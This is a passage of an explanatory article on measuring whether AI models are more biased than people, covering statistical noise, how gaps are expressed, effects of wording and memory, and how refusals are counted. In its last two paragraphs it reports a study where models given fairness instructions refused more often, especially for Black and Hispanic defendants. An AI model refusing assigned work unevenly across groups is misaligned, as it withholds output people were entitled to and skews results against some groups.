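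A model can fail in a group because it fits that group badly or because the answers were too noisy to show that it fits well. If the tests were independent, a model with a 90 percent chance of passing in each group would have a 25 percent chance of passing in all 13. All three failures occurred in the Latinx group, which makes a real mismatch more plausible, but the models were compared with the same raters, so unusual answers from a few people could have affected all the models' results. Data from more Latinx raters would help show whether the mismatch is real.

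### "More biased than people"

The same problem arises when researchers compare a hiring model with people. Suppose a model recommends applicants with white-sounding names 1.5 percentage points more often than identical applicants with Black-sounding names. It would look more biased than the Prolific crowd in the University of Washington experiment, which showed no clear preference for white candidates, but less biased than the large employers studied by Kline and colleagues, whose average gap was 2.1 points.

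The published figures imply that the employers' average combines a gap of roughly 5 points in the fifth of firms that discriminated most with a gap of 1.3 points in the rest. The model would then be much less biased than a typical firm in the first group but slightly more biased than one in the second, so its effect on an applicant's prospects would depend on which kind of firm adopted it.

Whether people or a model appear more biased can also depend on how researchers express the gap. If an employer contacts 22 percent of white applicants and 20 percent of equally qualified Black applicants, and a model recommends 63 and 60 percent, the model has the larger gap in percentage points, 3 against 2. But the employer contacts white applicants 10 percent more often than Black applicants, while the model recommends them only 5 percent more often.

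Results for models also depend on how researchers present the person. Eloundou and colleagues gave ChatGPT the user's name either through its memory of earlier chats or through instructions the user had saved. Across 66 tasks, harmful gender stereotypes were about twice as common with memory as with saved instructions, although the names were of the same kind. The rate also depended on the task, and for GPT-3.5, the oldest model, it was above 2 percent when users asked for a story but below 0.1 percent in a random sample of chats.

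Changing the question can have a similar effect. In the headline study, the models were most accurate when asked how likely a headline was to be true, and did significantly worse when asked how likely it was to be fake. The form of a question also affects people, as it did the Pennsylvania raters when they gave yes-or-no answers instead of probabilities. If a researcher asks the model and the crowd in different ways, part of the gap between them may come from the wording. The researcher could measure that part by trying several wordings on both.

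Instructions about fairness create another difference. Mallari and colleagues told the models that discrimination was illegal and that they should ignore protected characteristics. The instructions sometimes helped GPT-4o, but they made Llama predict far fewer cases of reoffending and lowered its accuracy in almost every condition. With these instructions, the models also refused to answer more often, and high refusal rates were more common for Black and Hispanic defendants than for white defendants.

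The crowd had to answer yes or no on whether a defendant would reoffend, so a researcher has to decide how to handle a model's refusals. Suppose a model predicts reoffending for 45 of 100 Black defendants and 45 of 100 white defendants, but refuses to answer for ten of the Black defendants and two of the white ones. If the researcher counts refusals as "no", the model has no racial gap. If the researcher drops them, the model predicts reoffending for 50 percent of the remaining Black defendants and 46 percent of the remaining white defendants. A crowd with a gap of 2 points would be more biased than the model by the first method and less biased by the second.
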